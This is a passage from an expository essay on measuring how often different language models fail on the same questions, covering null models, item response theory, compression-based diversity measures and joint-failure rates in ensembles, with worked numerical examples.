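The baseline is also easy to get wrong for forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 between models, and Spiro concludes that the three models amount to a single forecaster with some noise.

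Some of the questions had been settled as early as 2019, so the answers may have been in the models' training data. Spiro flagged 27.1% of the questions as probably leaked because all three models were right and extremely confident. On the remaining 414, the average correlation was 0.78, slightly higher than before. This check is weak because dropping only questions that every model got right raises the proportion of shared errors in the sample.

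A bigger problem is that every model's error depends on the same outcome. If an event does not happen, every forecast above zero is too high, and if it happens, every forecast below 100% is too low. Suppose half the events happen, and three forecasters each give an average probability of 62% to the events that happen and 38% to those that don't. Their forecasts vary independently around these averages, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

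- variance that the outcome adds to every forecaster's error: 0.38² = 0.144
- variance of each forecaster's own: 0.2² = 0.04
- correlation between two forecasters' errors: 0.144 ÷ 0.184 = 0.78

The mean squared error is 0.184, almost the same as GPT-4o's 0.183 and Gemini's 0.182. The correlations Spiro reports are therefore close to what forecasters this skilled would show even if their only shared source of error were not knowing the outcome. A better test would correlate the forecasts separately for events that happened and events that did not. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions.

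### Adding difficulty to the null model

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that judging whether models agree too much requires first choosing a null model and a population of models and questions. They call excess agreement "monoculture".

The simplest null model uses only accuracy. Under it, two language models with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ err independently, so they agree (both right or both wrong) with probability *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) on every question. Kim and Goel use more detailed versions of this baseline for multiple-choice questions.

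As Eckhardt and Lee showed for separately written programs, differences in difficulty make failures coincide even if the models fail independently on each question. Suppose two models each answer 95% of easy questions and 45% of hard ones correctly. If half the questions are hard, each model is right on 70% of them all, and both are wrong on

0.5 × 0.05² + 0.5 × 0.55² = 15.25%

compared with 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% by accuracy alone. Their errors correlate at 0.30.

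Jo and colleagues add difficulty with item response theory, a method from educational testing:

Pr(correct) = Φ(*a*θ + *d*)

Here θ is the language model's ability, *d* sets the question's difficulty (lower is harder), and *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. With θ = 0.5 and *a* = 1, a model has a 97.7% chance of answering an easy question with *d* = 1.5 correctly, and a 15.9% chance on a hard one with *d* = −1.5.

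An analyst has to estimate θ, *a* and *d* from the models' right and wrong answers, and can then measure the excess agreement:

1. Calculate the predicted probability of a correct answer for each model on each question.
2. Subtract it from the result, 1 for right or 0 for wrong. The difference is the residual.
3. Subtract each model's average residual, so that a general error in predicting its accuracy does not count.
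4. Correlate the residuals of two models across all questions.

A positive residual correlation means that the models succeed and fail together more often than the null model predicts. If two models with θ = 0.5 both fail the hard question, each has a residual of −0.159, and the product is 0.025. If both fail the easy question, each residual is −0.977 and the product is 0.95, so this joint failure counts nearly 40 times as much.

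In their first experiment, Jo and colleagues used 72 language models from HELM and 451 from Hugging Face. They treated every answer option as a separate item, so a tempting wrong option counted as an item that is hard to reject. With null models that left out item difficulty, the correlations between language models were mostly positive. Adding difficulty made the correlations much smaller, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

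### A population of similar models

This result could mean that the models share few errors beyond those that hard questions cause. It could also mean that the difficulty estimate already includes the shared errors, because the analyst infers difficulty only from how often the sampled models fail each question.

Suppose four models share a fault that makes them all fail question A. If the sample contains only these four, a null model that adjusts for question difficulty and overall accuracy predicts that all of them will fail A, so the residuals are zero and there is no excess agreement. Now suppose the sample also includes four models with the same overall accuracy that answer A correctly. The success rate on A rises from zero to 50%, and the null model predicts 50% for all eight. The first four now have residuals of −0.5 each, so their shared fault appears as a correlation, although their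 answers have not changed.

Jo and colleagues' second experiment shows this with real data. When they fitted the null model to OpenAI's models alone, it left almost no residual correlation among them. As they added models from other developers, the correlation among OpenAI's models returned. They repeated the test with 57 simpler models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The 40 random forests among them looked independent when the sample contained no other models, but looked correlated once Jo and colleagues added the 17 models of two other kinds and then 25 artificial ones that were right or wrong at random.

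When the sample contained only similar models, many questions appeared to be either very easy or very hard. Jo and colleagues also prove a bound on how far apart two fits of the null model can be when the data barely distinguish them. The bound is proportional to 1 ÷ √*h*, where *h* measures how much the models and questions vary in the direction where they vary least. The bound grows as *h* shrinks, so shared errors are hardest to measure when the models are most alike.

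To decide between the two explanations, Jo and colleagues gave each model two abilities instead of one. The HELM models still lined up along a single scale, closely related to accuracy. That is consistent with independence, but also with a sample too uniform to reveal shared errors. The Hugging Face models fell into two clusters, which roughly matched the models' developers and families rather than strengths in particular subjects. This is evidence that some of their errors come from a common origin, though it depends on the judgement that the null model should not account for origin.

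A few unusual models can also distort measured error correlations. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, which depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. After correcting for this, the remaining structure was barely significant, and Ali links it partly to two pairs of near-duplicate models.

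### Predicting which pairs will fail together

An operator choosing a second model would like to know the overlap before both have failed. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict it from ordinary writing. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how much two models' answers had in common by compressing them. If C(*x*) is the compressed length of text *x*, and *xy* is the two texts joined together, the distance between them is

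(C(*xy*) − min(C(*x*), C(*y*))) ÷ max(C(*x*), C(*y*))

Two texts that compress to 1,000 bytes each and to 1,400 together have a distance of 0.4, because the second adds only 400 bytes. If they had nothing in common, they would need about 2,000 bytes together and have a distance of about 1. Tieman and Markou then scrambled the order of the bytes, measured the distance again and removed the part of it that scrambling did not change, since that part reflects only which characters a model uses.

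Across the 703 pairs and ten test collections, models whose writing differed more shared fewer wrong answers. After allowing for accuracy and for differences in the meaning of the answers, the rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), and it was negative for all ten collections. The relationship is modest, but the writing used for the prediction was unrelated to the test questions.

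The measure of shared failure in this study also depends on which models are included. For each pair, Tieman and Markou used the other 36 models' answers to estimate the chance that the pair would give the same wrong answer to each question. This accounts for tempting wrong options better than assuming that all wrong options are equally likely, but agreement caused by a misconception common to all 38 models would count as chance. The study can therefore rank pairs within the group, but it can't show how independent any pair is.

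### A null model that fits every pattern

Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough null model can fit any pattern of joint failure. Suppose models A and B are both right on 85% of questions and both wrong on 10%, while only A is wrong on 3% and only B is wrong on 2%. A is then wrong on 13% and B on 12%. A null model based only on their accuracies predicts that both will be wrong on 0.13 × 0.12 = 1.56% of questions, less than a sixth of the observed 10%.

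Now let the null model have four types of question:

| Type | Share of questions | A's chance of being right | B's chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for both | 85% | 1 | 1 |
| Hard for both | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Hard only for A | 3% | 0 | 1 |
| Hard only for B | 2% | 1 | 0 |

Within each type, the models are independent. On questions that are hard for both, for instance, the probability that both fail is 1 × 1 = 1, the product of their separate probabilities. Over all questions, the probability that both fail is

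0.85 × 0 × 0 + 0.10 × 1 × 1 + 0.03 × 1 × 0 + 0.02 × 0 × 1 = 0.10

The null model matches the data exactly, so no excess agreement remains. The same construction works for any number of models, with one type of question for each possible pattern of right and wrong answers.

Such a null model doesn't explain the results, because its question types only restate them. But the residual correlations also shrink gradually under more reasonable null models as abilities are added. When Jo and colleagues increased the number of abilities from one to 64, the correlations fell towards zero on both leaderboards.

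Overall error counts cannot always show why two models fail on the same questions. In the earlier example, two models with 70% accuracy were both wrong on 15.25% of questions because half the questions were hard. Their accuracy and overlap would be the same if all questions were equally hard but a shared fault made both models fail on 11.3% of them, with each failing independently on 21% of the rest.

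A fleet's records have the same ambiguity. Suppose every robotaxi in a city runs a program that mishandles two of the city's 100 junctions. An analyst who adjusts for location will find two very difficult junctions and no excess correlation between the cars. **When all units share a fault, an analyst can mistake it for a hard environment.** As with the San Francisco power cut, comparing the cars with human drivers could still suggest that the program is at fault, unless the null model gives each junction one difficulty for robotaxis and another for human drivers.

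### Choosing a baseline for the decision

A designer of redundant systems needs the raw probability of joint failure. If one model checks another and both fail on the same 10% of inputs, errors on those inputs go uncaught, whether the cause is hard questions or shared training. Using 1.56% because the models are independent "after adjusting for difficulty" would understate the risk more than sixfold. The test inputs have to resemble those in actual use, because the share of hard ones largely determines the result.

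If 20 employers each independently interview a random quarter of applicants, only 0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.3% of applicants get no interview anywhere. In Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation, where the employers ranked applicants with different language models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so not every rejection was an error, but applying to more employers helps less than it would if the employers chose independently.

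With more than two models, knowing how often each pair fails together is not enough. Suppose three models each fail on half of all inputs, and four failure patterns each occur on a quarter of inputs.

| Patterns of failure | Each pair fails together | All three fail | At least two fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three; only A; only B; only C | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| None; A and B; A and C; B and C | 25% | 0% | 75% |

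In both groups, every pair of models looks independent, because the two fail together on 25% of inputs, which is 0.5 × 0.5. If one correct answer is enough, the second group is better because at least one of its models is always right. But if the models vote, the first group is better, because the second loses the vote on three quarters of inputs. A designer therefore has to measure how often the whole arrangement fails.

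Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, a preprint from the company KAIKAKU, measured how often 67 models all fail on the same problem. All of them were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%), compared with 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs. With only 17 such problems, a few mistakes in the answer key would matter, since a wrong key makes every correct model appear to fail.

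Chen explains the excess with a formula much like the Atwood model for reactor components:

β(*m*) = π + (1 − π)α₀^*m*

Here β(*m*) is the probability that all *m* models fail (not the beta factor), π is the share of inputs on which every model fails, and α₀ is each model's failure probability on the other inputs. If π is 5% and α₀ is 20%, two models both fail on 8.8% of inputs and five all fail on 5.03%. Adding more models cannot bring the joint failure rate below 5%.

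The question format also affects the raw figure. Of 79 multiple-choice science questions, none was missed by every model. When Chen removed the answer options, 10 of them were missed by every model. A designer whose system must write its own answers should not rely on a multiple-choice test.

A majority vote can miss the right answer even when one of the models gives it. In the Colombian law test, at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

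The null model based on accuracy alone suits someone who has only the published accuracy scores and wants to know how misleading it is to multiply the error rates. In the example of models A and B, multiplying them gives a result that is off by a factor of 6.4. This comparison does not identify the cause of the discrepancy, and the size of the discrepancy depends on the mix of easy and hard questions.

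Testing whether shared training caused the overlap requires a baseline, or null model, that adjusts for question difficulty, because hard questions would cause some joint failures even among models trained separately on different data. The difficulty estimates should come at least partly from people or from systems with different training, so that they don't depend entirely on the models under study. The null model should not adjust for developer or model family, because that would remove the effect being tested. Jo and colleagues recommend trying several reasonable null models and investigating any differences in the results. A correlation that remains under all of them is still only indirect evidence about training. A direct test would be to change only the training data and check whether the shared errors change.

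The remedy for shared errors depends on which part of the training causes them. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, distinguish errors that come from the data sample from errors that come from random choices during training. Retraining with new random choices can produce models that fail on different inputs if the errors come from those choices, but it helps little if they come from the sample. Suppose a model learns to screen loan applications from 1,000 examples, and one kind of creditworthy applicant makes up 1 in 1,000 of the population. The sample has a 37% chance of containing no such applicant, by the same arithmetic as for the early machines in a staged rollout. If it contains none, every model trained on it may reject these applicants, however many times the bank retrains.
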